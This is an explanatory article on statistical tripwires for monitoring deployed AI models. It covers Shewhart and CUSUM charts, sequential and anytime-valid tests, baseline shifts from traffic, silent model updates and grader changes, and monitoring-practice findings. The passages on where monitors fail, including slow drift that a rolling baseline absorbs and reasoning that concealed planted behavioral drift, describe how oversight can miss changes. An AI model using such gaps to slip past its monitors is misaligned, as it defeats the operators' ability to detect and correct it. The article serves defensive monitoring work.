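# Setting numeric tripwires for the behavior of deployed AI models when baselines shift

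## What a numeric tripwire is and why its baseline moves

A numeric tripwire is a measured quantity with a limit set in advance and a response that follows when the quantity crosses it. Organizations that run artificial intelligence (AI) models use tripwires to notice when a deployed model starts to behave worse than its baseline, or normal level, for instance by giving more wrong answers or breaking more content rules. This baseline shifts, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model.

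A complete tripwire has five parts. The metric is the quantity measured, such as the share of answers that break a rule. The baseline is the metric's usual level and variation. The limit is the value, or the distance from the baseline, at which somebody must act. The checking schedule sets how often someone compares the metric with the limit, and the response is the action required when the metric crosses the limit.

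Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a working example at the American retailer Target. Every four hours a language model scores a sample of the store's product recommendations from 1 to 10 for relevance, and the system flags every pair of products that scores 3 or less. The metric is the share of pairs flagged, and the baseline is the average of that share over the past seven days, or about 42 runs. A rise of 15 percentage points above the baseline produces a warning, and a rise of 25 points produces a critical alert. The only response is a message to the channel that already carries alerts about single products. By contrast, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, documents a model-hosting service that returns to the old version if error rates set off an alarm during an update. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* lists stronger automatic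 measures, up to shutting the system down.

A dashboard may show the same metric, but the viewer has to decide when a movement is large enough to matter. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguish notifications sent to people from displays that people have to check. An experiment in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) suggests how judgment without a fixed limit can fail. The experimenters gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese language model, hourly summaries of ten normal days and of the days since a program went into service, and asked it after each day whether the service had changed. In 57% of 46 deployments of programs from the coding agent Codex, it answered "changed" before anything had. For programs from three other models, the figure ranged from 71% to 100%. A human viewer might well be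 steadier. On 25 deployments where the programs carried their own fixed checks, the difference in favor of the checks was too small to distinguish from chance. With a fixed limit, however, one can calculate the false-alarm rate beforehand.

A tripwire is checked every day on whatever inputs users send, whereas a test before release runs once, on one version of the model, with inputs the testers chose. Because the check is repeated, a tripwire has many more opportunities to go off by chance.

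### The chatbot example

Suppose a company runs a customer chatbot on a model it rents from a vendor. Each day it samples 1,000 conversations at random, and a grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) marks those in which the chatbot broke a rule. Normally the grader marks 1% of the sample, or ten conversations a day on average. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so a day with 6 or 14 marked conversations is not unusual.

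Suppose the company sets its limit at 20 marked conversations in a day. A false alarm occurs when the count reaches the limit although nothing that matters has changed. If the true rate stays at 1%, this happens by chance about once in 300 days. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. If the true rate doubles to 2%, each day has a little better than an even chance of reaching 20, and the alarm comes after about two days on average. If the rate rises only to 1.3%, the average wait is 24 days. A missed change is a real change that never sets off the alarm. If the vendor introduced a fault that raised the rate to 1.3% and repaired it a week later, the company would miss it about three times in four.

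Lowering the limit to 16 cuts the average time to detect the 1.3% fault from 24 days to about four, but it also causes a false alarm roughly every three weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats any monitoring procedure as a rule for when to raise the alarm, and a good rule as one that keeps false alarms under control while making the delay as short as possible.

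### What moves the baseline

All of these figures assume that 1% remains the normal rate. Three things can move it.

A traffic shift is a change in who uses the model or what they ask, while the model stays the same. The company runs a back-to-school promotion, new users try harder to provoke the chatbot, and the rate settles at 1.5%. With the limit at 20, the alarm now goes off about one day in eight. Those alarms are false if the tripwire is meant to detect whether the vendor has altered the model, but correct if it is meant to track how many users receive a rule-breaking answer.

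A model change is any change to the served system that alters its outputs for the same input. It can be a change to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes every conversation), the filters, the routing of requests between models, or the numerical precision. If a vendor loosens a filter overnight, for example, the rate of the monitored behavior could double. Vendors announce some model changes. A silent update is one the vendor makes without telling users or changing the version name.

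The grader can also change. Suppose the company starts grading with a newer language model that misses half of the violations. The daily count falls from ten to five, though the chatbot behaves as before. This can hide a real deterioration, because if the true rate of violations then doubles, the count returns to ten and looks normal.

In each case the company sees only a daily count. Measurements in *MOSS* suggest how far each cause can move such a number. When Nesen and colleagues rewrote the scoring instructions for their grader, OpenAI's model o3, the share of flagged pairs fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on nearly the same set of about 420 product pairs. Under the new instructions, the share was 28.4% in a production run of 1,773 pairs, which covered more of the catalog and more rarely bought items. This is the paper's closest example of a traffic shift, but the candidate recommendations also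 differed. Repairing the recommendation algorithm cut the share from 41.6% to 9.8% for the same 99 starting products. It also raised the average score by 2.25 points. MOSS treats any sudden rise of two points as suspicious, so this improvement would have set off an alarm if the live average had moved as far.

The grader's shift is the smallest of these three shifts, but changing the grader can still have a large effect. The instructions that worked well for o3 made another OpenAI model, GPT-5, much worse at grading. Its AUC, the probability that a grader ranks a bad recommendation as worse than a good one, dropped from 0.836 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. Nesen and colleagues point out that the company behind a grading model may replace it without notice, so an unannounced update can change the grader as well as the product.

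One remedy is to let the baseline move too, by averaging over recent days as Target does. A rolling baseline adjusts to harmless shifts, but it also adjusts to slow harm. MOSS therefore also compares the seven-day average with a thirty-day one and warns at a gap of 10 points. A slow enough decline can still go undetected. If the flagged share climbs by half a point every day, the latest figure stays about two points above the seven-day average, which stays about six points above the thirty-day average. Neither comparison triggers a warning, although the share rises by 15 points a month. Target's separate limits on average scores might catch such a drift, and so might periodically rescoring a fixed set of examples, which Nesen and colleagues recommend alongside the rolling check. Freezing the baseline at, say, January's level keeps slow decline visible, but then every lasting change in the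 users sets off an alarm that stays on.

### What NIST found about monitoring practice

Few organizations seem to have settled these questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems that practitioners and researchers consider unsolved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

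The work combined a literature review with three online workshops. The review began in April 2025 with 23 papers and grew to 87. The workshops, held that April and May, drew 33 specialists from federal agencies, then 26 from universities, companies and civil society, then 157 people at a session for NIST's AI Consortium. Those counts add up to 216, but the total in the report's appendix is over 250. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme. NIST staff worked from notes and chat logs, not recordings, so the quotations are close but not exact.

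From this material Rao and colleagues drew six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational: whether it keeps up consistent service across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality.
- Security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it adheres to the relevant laws, standards and directives.
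- Large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing".

The chatbot's rule-breaking rate could sit under functionality, security or compliance, depending on the rule, and the report concedes that its categories overlap.

The attendees' complaints cover every part of a tripwire. One said of the metric that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Attendees asked whether anyone had established a baseline at all, and Rao and colleagues list setting performance baselines and thresholds as a separate gap. Attendees wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. They asked how often to check, and whether "continuous" really meant continuous. They were also unclear on the plan for responding once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Finally, they reported a shortage of reliable reference answers for a grader to check a model's outputs against.

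AI 800-4 records these gaps but proposes no limit for any metric and no procedure for choosing one. It also cannot establish how common the gaps are, because the organizers invited attendees to the two smaller workshops for their expertise and nobody surveyed a representative set of companies. Its findings do agree with those of Naveed and colleagues, who worked from different material. Configuring thresholds is among the most widely reported monitoring techniques in their 94 sources. Yet 15 sources report trouble with thresholds and alert quality, and nine cite a lack of accepted standards, a problem that only two sources address.

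Official guidance has been slow to follow. The office that produced the report, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In early December 2026, the center's news list included a draft on evaluation practices and a document on incident response, but no guide to monitoring deployed systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated November 2, still listed monitoring and evidence collection as future activities.

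### The kinds of evidence

In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool, and 45 of them offer no formal evaluation. Another 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Most of the untested claims come from industry material, especially the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Evidence about tripwires therefore has to come from several kinds of sources.

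Statisticians can prove how often a given rule will raise a false alarm and how long it will take to detect a change of a given size. These proofs usually assume a known and stable baseline, an assumption that deployed models tend to violate.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two small open models further on subtly harmful medical advice, then measured how far the models' behavior had moved. Because the researchers made the change themselves, they knew what a monitor should have found. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness rather than the AI grader, so asking more questions improved precision, while a better grader would not have. For any result of "no drift", the method also gives the size of drift that could have gone undetected. Letting the models reason for a few hundred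 tokens (short pieces of text) before answering concealed most of the change. It is not known whether the same holds for large commercial models, and a deliberately planted fault may not resemble the faults that vendors introduce by accident.

Field measurements come from real users and real changes, but it is hard to establish which defects were actually present. In more than six months of operation, MOSS found two confirmed defects, and nobody knows how many it missed. Nesen and colleagues describe their limits as "initial operator-selected heuristics" and have not yet measured the false-alarm rate or detection delay.

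Incident reports can show in detail how a particular check failed, but they are little help in estimating how often checks fail, because nobody reports a change they didn't notice. Company policies and laws are good evidence of what an organization has committed to do when a metric reaches a certain level, but they give very little reason to think the level was well chosen.

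## Control charts and sequential tests

The chatbot company's limit of 20 marked conversations a day follows a rule from factory quality control. In the 1920s the engineer Walter Shewhart began plotting production-line measurements on charts, with limits drawn a fixed distance from the normal level. The usual distance is three standard deviations. For the chatbot, that puts the upper limit at 10 + 3 × 3.15 = 19.4 marked conversations, or 1.94% of the sample. Counts are whole numbers, so the alarm goes off at 20.

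The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* treats a Shewhart chart as one fixed-size test, repeated on each new sample until a sample fails. Its average run length (ARL), the mean number of checks until an alarm, is therefore the inverse of the chance of an alarm at each check. At the normal rate of 1%, the binomial distribution gives a 0.33% chance of reaching 20 in a day, so the ARL is 304 days. At 1.5%, the daily chance is 12.3% and the ARL is 8.1 days. The ARL should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real change, when it equals the average detection delay.

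An ARL of 304 days is an average, so the first false alarm can come much sooner. The risk is small and the same each day, which gives the company a 9% chance of a false alarm in the first month and a 28% chance in the first hundred days.

A Shewhart chart tests each day's count separately, so it misses evidence that builds up over several days. Suppose the counts on five successive days are 14, 11, 17, 16 and 18. None reaches 20, but their average is 15.2, which would be very surprising over five days if the true rate were still 1%.

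### Wald's sequential test

The mathematician Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test, which accumulates evidence without fixing the amount of data in advance. His companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), explains that the tester first chooses how much risk of each wrong decision to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

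The test compares two specific hypotheses, such as that the chatbot's violation rate is 1% and that it is 1.5%. A marked conversation is 1.5 times as probable under the higher rate, so it adds log 1.5, or 0.405, to a running total. An unmarked conversation is slightly less probable under the higher rate (98.5% against 99%), so it subtracts 0.00506. The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the higher rate explains the data than the lower rate does. It falls by 0.96 on a day with ten marked conversations and rises by 1.09 on a day with fifteen.

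The tester stops when the total passes an upper or a lower limit. Limits at plus and minus 3.0, the logarithm of 20, keep each kind of error below 5%. At the average daily movements above, the test needs about three days to decide either way. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis. That exact result requires independent observations that all follow the same distribution, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) note in *Beyond boundaries*.

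The test is poorly suited to monitoring, though, because it is designed to distinguish between two rates, one of which has held all along, and the company wants to know whether the rate changed on some unknown day. If the company kept adding to the same total, a hundred normal days would bring it to about −96. If the rate then rose to 1.5%, the total would take nearly three months to climb back to zero.

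### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple repair, which is to return the total to zero whenever it turns negative. The result is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. In the log-likelihood units of Wald's test, its rule is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ),

where Zₙ is the evidence from day n, and the alarm goes off when Wₙ reaches a limit. Good days can no longer build up credit against a later fault.

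The company can run the same chart in whole conversations. Each day's evidence equals 0.4105 × (Xₙ − 12.33), where Xₙ is the number of marked conversations, so dividing by 0.4105 gives

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − k).

The reference value k is the daily count at which the evidence is neutral. It lies about halfway between the normal level, here 10, and the level the company wants to detect, here 15. Rounding 12.33 down to 12 keeps the arithmetic simple. With no change, the sum falls by two conversations a day on average and stays near zero. After an increase to 1.5%, it rises by three a day. The limit h sets how large the sum must grow before the alarm.

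With h = 12, the sum over the five days above goes to 2, 1, 6, 10 and then 16, so the alarm goes off on the fifth day, although no single count was extreme. The sum also gives an estimate of when the change began. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), uses the first observation after the sum was last zero. An engineer could compare that date with the vendor's release notes.

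A formula by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives, helps to choose h. With k and h in standard deviations,

ARL ≈ (eˣ − x − 1) / 2k², where x = 2k(h + 1.166).

For the chatbot, k is two conversations above the baseline, or 0.636 standard deviations. To match the Shewhart chart's 304 days, h must be 3.18 standard deviations, or ten conversations. The same formula gives the delay after a change, with the size of the change subtracted from k. A rise from 10 to 15 marked conversations is 1.59 standard deviations, so k becomes −0.954 and the ARL is 4.0 days, half the Shewhart chart's delay.

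Siegmund's formula slightly overstates the time between false alarms because it assumes bell-shaped data, while counts of rare events have a longer upper tail. Under the binomial distribution, a limit of 10 produces a false alarm roughly every 170 days. Raising the limit to 12 lengthens that to about 350 days, and the delay at 1.5% becomes 4.6 days. The table compares this chart with the daily limit of 20.

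| True violation rate | Mean days to alarm, daily limit of 20 | Mean days to alarm, CUSUM with k = 12 and h = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 304 | about 350 |
| 1.3% | 24 | about 10 |
| 1.5% | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms and detects modest rises much faster. It has no advantage against a doubling, because a single day's count is then usually enough to trigger an alarm. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* finds the same pattern for bell-shaped data. Its CUSUM takes 10 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while its Shewhart chart takes 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is faster, averaging 2.0 observations to the CUSUM's 2.6. The chapter notes that quality engineers often run both. However, each chart adds its own false alarms.

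The chatbot's CUSUM detects only increases. A mirror-image chart, which adds up shortfalls below the baseline, would detect a new grader that missed half of the violations. According to Bourazas, the two false-alarm rates add when the charts run together, so a company that wants one false alarm in 200 checks must set each chart to one in 400.

When the vendor claims to have fixed a fault, the company can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero, so that the alarm sounds sooner if the fix failed. In the chapter's example, this head start cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the ARL without a change falls only from 465 to 430.

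### How fast can detection be?

Lowering any rule's limit makes it faster, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) gave the problem the form that statisticians still use. Lorden considered every rule whose ARL without a change is at least a chosen number, γ. For each rule he took the worst average delay over every possible time of the change and every possible run of data before it. The data before the change matter because a CUSUM already at 10 will react sooner than one at zero.

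Lorden showed that for large γ no rule can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

log γ / I,

and that Page's CUSUM achieves it. I is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change, measured in the units of Wald's test. For the chatbot at 1.5% it is the 1.09 a day calculated earlier. With γ at 304 the formula gives 5.2 days, close enough to the 4.6 days in the table for an approximation that becomes exact only as false alarms grow very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, later removed the approximation: for any false-alarm rate, a CUSUM designed for the right before-and-after distributions has the shortest possible worst-case delay.

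Suppose the company can tolerate only one false alarm in ten years. With the daily rule, it must raise the limit from 20 to 23, which increases the delay at 1.5% from 8 days to 32. Because of the logarithm, the CUSUM can reach the same false-alarm rate with about two extra days of delay, roughly seven in all. A company that has cut its false alarms by raising a daily limit has probably slowed detection more than necessary.

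Any method takes longer to detect small changes, because the evidence from a sample of a given size shrinks roughly with the square of the change. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.25% instead of 1.5%, each day provides only about a quarter as much evidence. Evidence grows in direct proportion to sample size, so grading 4,000 conversations a day would make detection roughly as fast as for the larger rise.

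The optimality theorem covers only one specified change, and a company seldom knows beforehand how bad a fault will be. Lorden also analyzed a chart that searches over a range of possible changes. It needs more computation but still matches the best achievable delay for each change, to a first approximation. The CUSUM's optimality also depends on using worst-case delay as the criterion. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report a numerical comparison in which the CUSUM was faster than a rival method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, when the change came soon after monitoring began, but slower when it came late. A tripwire on a stable product may well run for a long time before anything happens, so the CUSUM is not the best choice by every standard. But if the theory's assumptions hold, nothing in the theory suggests that a company using a CUSUM is missing a dramatically faster alternative.

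### An estimated baseline

The assumptions behind control charts mostly do not hold for deployed AI. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a guide to monitoring hospital algorithms, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) note that the CUSUM requires the mean and variance before the change to be known. They also point out that many control charts come from manufacturing, where data are more uniform and engineers have finer control over data collection.

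The chatbot company has to estimate its normal rate from past conversations. Thirty days of grading yield about 300 marked conversations, and a count of that size varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, or 6%. So the company could easily measure 1% when the true rate is 1.06%. False alarms would then come every 163 days instead of every 304 with the daily limit at 20, and roughly every 120 days instead of every 350 with the CUSUM. The CUSUM is affected more because the error has the same effect as a small, lasting rise, which the chart is designed to detect.

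Overestimating the baseline causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Suppose the company used only one week of data, which happened to average 11.2 violations a day when the true average was 10. Its three-standard-deviation limit would be 22. A rise to 1.5% would then take 19 days to detect on average instead of eight, and nothing on the chart would show that the limit was too high.

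A longer baseline period would reduce the error, but halving the error takes four times as much data. To know the chatbot's rate to within 1% of its value, the company would need about 10,000 marked conversations, or 1,000 days of grading at the present pace. A vendor may well change the model several times in that period, and the baseline would then average over versions that no longer exist. Grading more conversations per day would avoid this problem but cost more.

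Self-starting charts are another option, and they allow monitoring to begin within days. They compare each new observation with the mean and standard deviation of all the earlier ones, and convert the difference into a standard score that accounts for how few earlier observations there are. The baseline improves as data accumulate. But if the vendor alters the model early, say in the second week, the baseline is still imprecise and the change is harder to detect. Unless the alarm goes off quickly, the new behavior becomes part of the baseline.

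Statisticians have also studied the problem directly. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, developed a general method for building charts when the type of baseline distribution is known but one of its parameters is not, and for approximating the charts' false-alarm rates. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observes that most research fixes the false-alarm rate at one given baseline and then minimizes the delay. Mei instead fixes the acceptable delay at one given bad level and then makes false alarms as rare as possible. This may suit some AI tripwires better, because a company often has a clearer idea of what violation rate would be unacceptable than of what rate is normal.

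### Days and users that are not independent

The calculations so far also assume that each conversation is like an independent toss of the same coin. Weekly cycles break this assumption. Suppose the chatbot's rate is 0.8% on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, when a different crowd uses it. The average over the week is still 1%, but each weekend day has a 12% chance of reaching 20, so the Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about once every four weeks. Feng and colleagues suggest modeling the expected value from known sources of variation and charting the residuals (observed minus expected values). For the chatbot, this could be as simple as using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends.

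One day's values can also depend on those of the days before, as when an online joke about the chatbot spreads and fades over a week. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM designed to have an ARL of 200 has an actual ARL of 38 if half of each observation's deviation from the mean carries over to the next. If the carry-over is negative, so that high values tend to precede low ones, the ARL rises to 743 and the chart becomes slow to signal. The standard remedy is again to chart residuals, here from a model that predicts each value from the ones before it.

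Marked conversations can also cluster within a single day, because someone who provokes the chatbot once often tries again. Suppose, as an extreme case, that marked conversations always come in pairs, both from the same user and both in the sample. The daily average remains ten, but the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 4.5, and the limit of 20 now produces a false alarm every month. The company could prevent this by sampling at most one conversation per user, though the metric would then give heavy users less weight. Or it could keep the sample and set the limit from the variation it observes between normal days, which includes the effect of clusters, rather than from the binomial formula.

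Batch means address several of these problems at once. The company averages the metric over blocks long enough that each average is nearly uncorrelated with the next, and charts the averages. Weekly blocks remove the weekend cycle. In the simple case without clusters, a week of 7,000 conversations has about 70 violations and a three-standard-deviation limit of 95. False alarms would come about once in eight years, and a rise to 1.5% that began at the start of a week would take about eight days to detect, the same as with the daily chart. But the weekly chart reacts more slowly to severe faults. If the rate doubles on a Monday, the daily chart usually detects it by Wednesday, while the weekly chart cannot signal until Sunday night.

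A change in variance can set off an alarm even if the mean stays the same. In another of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation of the data without changing the mean cuts the ARL of a CUSUM from 200 to about 15. For an AI product, this could happen when a few large customers start sending automated traffic in bursts. Such an alarm reflects a real change, but an investigator who assumes that the violation rate has risen will look for the wrong fault. A separate chart for the variance makes it easier to tell a change in variance from a change in the mean.

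Sample size affects the variance more predictably. If the company can grade only 250 conversations on a holiday, the three-standard-deviation limit for that day should be 2.9%, not 1.94%. A dashboard with one fixed percentage line would give too many false alarms on quiet days and too few alarms on busy ones.

### The modern formulation

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, a 2026 discussion article by the statistician Yao Xie, restates the problem so that dependence is part of it from the beginning. Xie records each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows. The prompt may depend on everything that came before, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their results back into the conversation. A scoring rule reduces each interaction to a number Zₜ, such as whether the answer broke a rule. The monitor then computes a statistic Wₜ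 from all the scores so far, and the alarm time is

τ = the first t at which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b,

with b chosen to control false alarms under a reference regime, meaning a period of operation that the company accepts as normal. Shewhart's chart and Page's CUSUM both fit this form, with different choices of W.

In the classical model, the scores follow one distribution before the change and another after it. Xie argues that for language models, the more relevant event is a change in the distribution of the next score *given the past*. If a user has provoked three violations in a row, a fourth is unsurprising and should add little to the evidence, while the same violation from a user with a long, uneventful history should add more. This extends the residual method from daily averages to single interactions.

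Part of the classical theory still holds for dependent data. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe how Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's lower bound on the delay to such data in 1998, provided that the average evidence per observation converges to a stable value. But the evidence is a ratio of two conditional probabilities, so computing it requires a model of how each score depends on the history, both in normal operation and after a fault. Xie's article gives no such model and no false-alarm rates or delays for a real system. Xie also warns that after an alarm, the old calibration may have to be suspended and rebuilt for the new regime. The chatbot company would then have to collect a new baseline while the product is in use, and its limits would be least reliable just after the model had changed.

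## Alarms that remain valid under continuous checking

Any control chart sets off a false alarm sooner or later, and the ARL measures only how long that takes on average. A company might want a stricter guarantee, such as a 1% chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level doesn't provide this kind of guarantee, because its 5% false positive rate applies only to a single test on a sample whose size the tester fixed beforehand.

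### Repeated looks

Suppose the chatbot company pools all the conversations it has graded since launch and tests every evening whether their violation rate differs from 1%. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). A year of daily tests raises it to a little under 50%.

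With unlimited data, continuous checking makes a false alarm certain. The chance error in the pooled rate shrinks as conversations accumulate, but the test's limit shrinks at the same pace. Measured in standard errors, the pooled rate keeps fluctuating and will eventually pass any fixed limit. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the warning about this practice to 1940, when Feller saw it in studies of extra-sensory perception. Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In simulations for *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on comparing versions of a website, the error rate was more than double its nominal level by 10,000 observations, which is the number of conversations the chatbot company grades in ten days.

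A stricter limit at each look can restore the intended error rate. For ten looks, McPherson's table gives 1.07% per look instead of 5%. A monitor with no end date has to divide its 5% among infinitely many looks, so the shares must keep shrinking. Under one common division, the test on the last evening of the first year would need a level of about 0.00002%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this approach and found that it loses much of the data's statistical power. The approach treats every look as a separate chance of a false alarm, although each night's pooled sample is almost the same as the previous night's.

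### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

An *e-process* measures evidence in a way that repeated looking cannot inflate. It behaves like the wealth of a bettor who starts with one dollar and cannot expect to profit if nothing has changed. Suppose the bettor wagers that the chatbot's violation rate is 2%, at odds that are fair if it is 1%. A marked conversation is twice as probable at 2%, so it doubles the bettor's wealth. A clean conversation multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the gains and losses balance:

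0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1.

Under Ville's inequality, from 1939, the probability that such a bettor's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. If more than one bettor in a hundred could reach $100 and stop there, bettors would on average end up with more than the $1 they started with, and the game would not be fair. So a company that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. It can check after every conversation or once a month, and it can decide when to check based on what it has already seen. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

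The wealth falls to about 4% of its previous value on an ordinary day, with ten marked conversations in 1,000, and grows fiftyfold on a day with 20. If the rate is 2% from the start, the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.0039 per conversation, so the wealth passes 100 after about 1,200 conversations, a little over a day's grading. Raising the limit to 1,000 cuts the false-alarm probability to 0.1% but delays the alarm by about 600 conversations.

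This wealth is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test. Ramdas and colleagues explain that when both rates are known, the likelihood ratio is the best bet because it makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest. The guarantee also holds if the company knows only that the baseline is at most 1%, because the bettor loses on average at any true rate below 1%. The conversations can be dependent, as long as the chance of a violation, given everything that came before, never exceeds 1%.

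The company also has to choose which rate to bet on. A bet on 2% loses wealth in the long run at any true rate below about 1.44%. If the rate were 1.3% from the first day, there would be about a three-in-four chance that the alarm never went off. The usual solution is to split the dollar among bets on several rates, since a mixture of fair bets is itself fair. Putting half on 1.3% and half on 2% leaves the company with at least half of what the better bet alone would have returned. If the true rate is 2%, splitting the dollar this way delays the alarm by fewer than 200 conversations.

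Betting still requires an accurate baseline. If the company measures 1% when the normal rate is 1.06%, the game slightly favors the bettor, and the limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability rises from 1% to about 2%. Users who repeatedly provoke the chatbot weaken the guarantee more, because after one violation the chance of another is far above 1%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) addresses a similar problem in surveys where each respondent answers several questions. Its method converts an ordinary test statistic into an e-process and allows any dependence among one person's answers. A company could treat each user as a respondent, but the guarantee is approximate, becomes more accurate as the number of users grows, and requires users to be independent of one another.

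Sometimes the odds are unknown and have to be estimated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors AI agents that carry out a task in many steps, with a second model scoring each step. It estimates the likelihood ratio from a few hundred past tasks. Because an estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, it does not use the 1/α rule. It records the highest value the ratio reached in each successful past task and sets the limit near the top of those values. This works because an agent completes many separate tasks, and the successful ones show how high the ratio climbs when nothing is wrong, whereas a company that monitors a whole product has only one history to learn from.

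### After a long quiet period

The bettor has the same weakness as Wald's running total. During 30 quiet days, the bettor's wealth shrinks from $1 to about $10⁻⁴¹. If the violation rate then doubles, the bettor must win back those losses before reaching $100, which stretches the delay from a little over one day to about 25 days.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by starting new bettors all the time. Suppose one joins each morning with a fresh dollar. Whenever the change comes, somebody has only just started and has lost almost nothing. The company can track the combined wealth of all the bettors, M, with a simple rule:

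Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1),

where Lₙ is the factor by which day n's conversations multiply every stake. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in betting form. Tracking only the richest bettor gives a version of Page's CUSUM.

An alarm at M = 300 guarantees an ARL of at least 300 days. By day n the bettors have staked n dollars. If nothing has changed, their expected total holdings are no more than the amount staked, even on a day chosen by looking at the data. They hold at least 300 dollars when the alarm goes off, so on average at least 300 days must have passed. With this limit, the chatbot company would detect a doubling in about two days, whether it came in the first month or the third year.

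The CUSUM in the previous section is equally fast, but its ARL of about 350 days assumes a binomial distribution. The e-detector's guarantee holds for any data on which the bets are fair or unfavorable. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose winning and losing margins fit no standard distribution and vary from season to season. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change was −1 or worse. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, their detector signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

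A long ARL is still a weaker guarantee than a small lifetime probability of a false alarm. Shin and colleagues point out that a company can keep the stronger guarantee by giving later bettors smaller stakes, so that the stakes never total more than one dollar. Later changes then take longer to detect, but the delay typically grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. For example, the bettor who joins on day n could receive 1/(n(n + 1)) dollars. With an alarm at 100, a doubling after 30 quiet days would take about three days to detect instead of 25, and a doubling after 1,000 quiet days about five. The smaller stakes delay detection more when the fault is small. For a rise to 1.5%, they would add nearly two weeks by day 1,000.

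### Comparing the running average with a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their alarm to ignore changes that are real but too small to matter. Each output receives a loss between 0 and 1, which for the chatbot is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The *risk* is the expected loss, and the *tolerance* is the increase in risk that the company will accept without an alarm.

The method compares two bounds. From data collected before deployment, the company computes an upper bound on the baseline risk. During deployment, it keeps updating a lower bound on the *running risk*, the average risk since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

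lower bound on running risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so the company can check it at any time. If the lower and upper bounds each have at most a 0.5% chance of ever being wrong, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The upper bound accounts for uncertainty in the baseline, which the control charts ignored. With a month of grading, the chatbot's upper bound would be about 1.1%, so with a tolerance of half a percentage point, the alarm would go off when the lower bound passed 1.6%.

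In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network to read clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. They wanted an alarm only if the error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image did consistent harm, and a person inspecting the images might have dismissed it because it looks like the mildest. A monitor that reacted to any change in the inputs would also have raised alarms for the harmless distortions.

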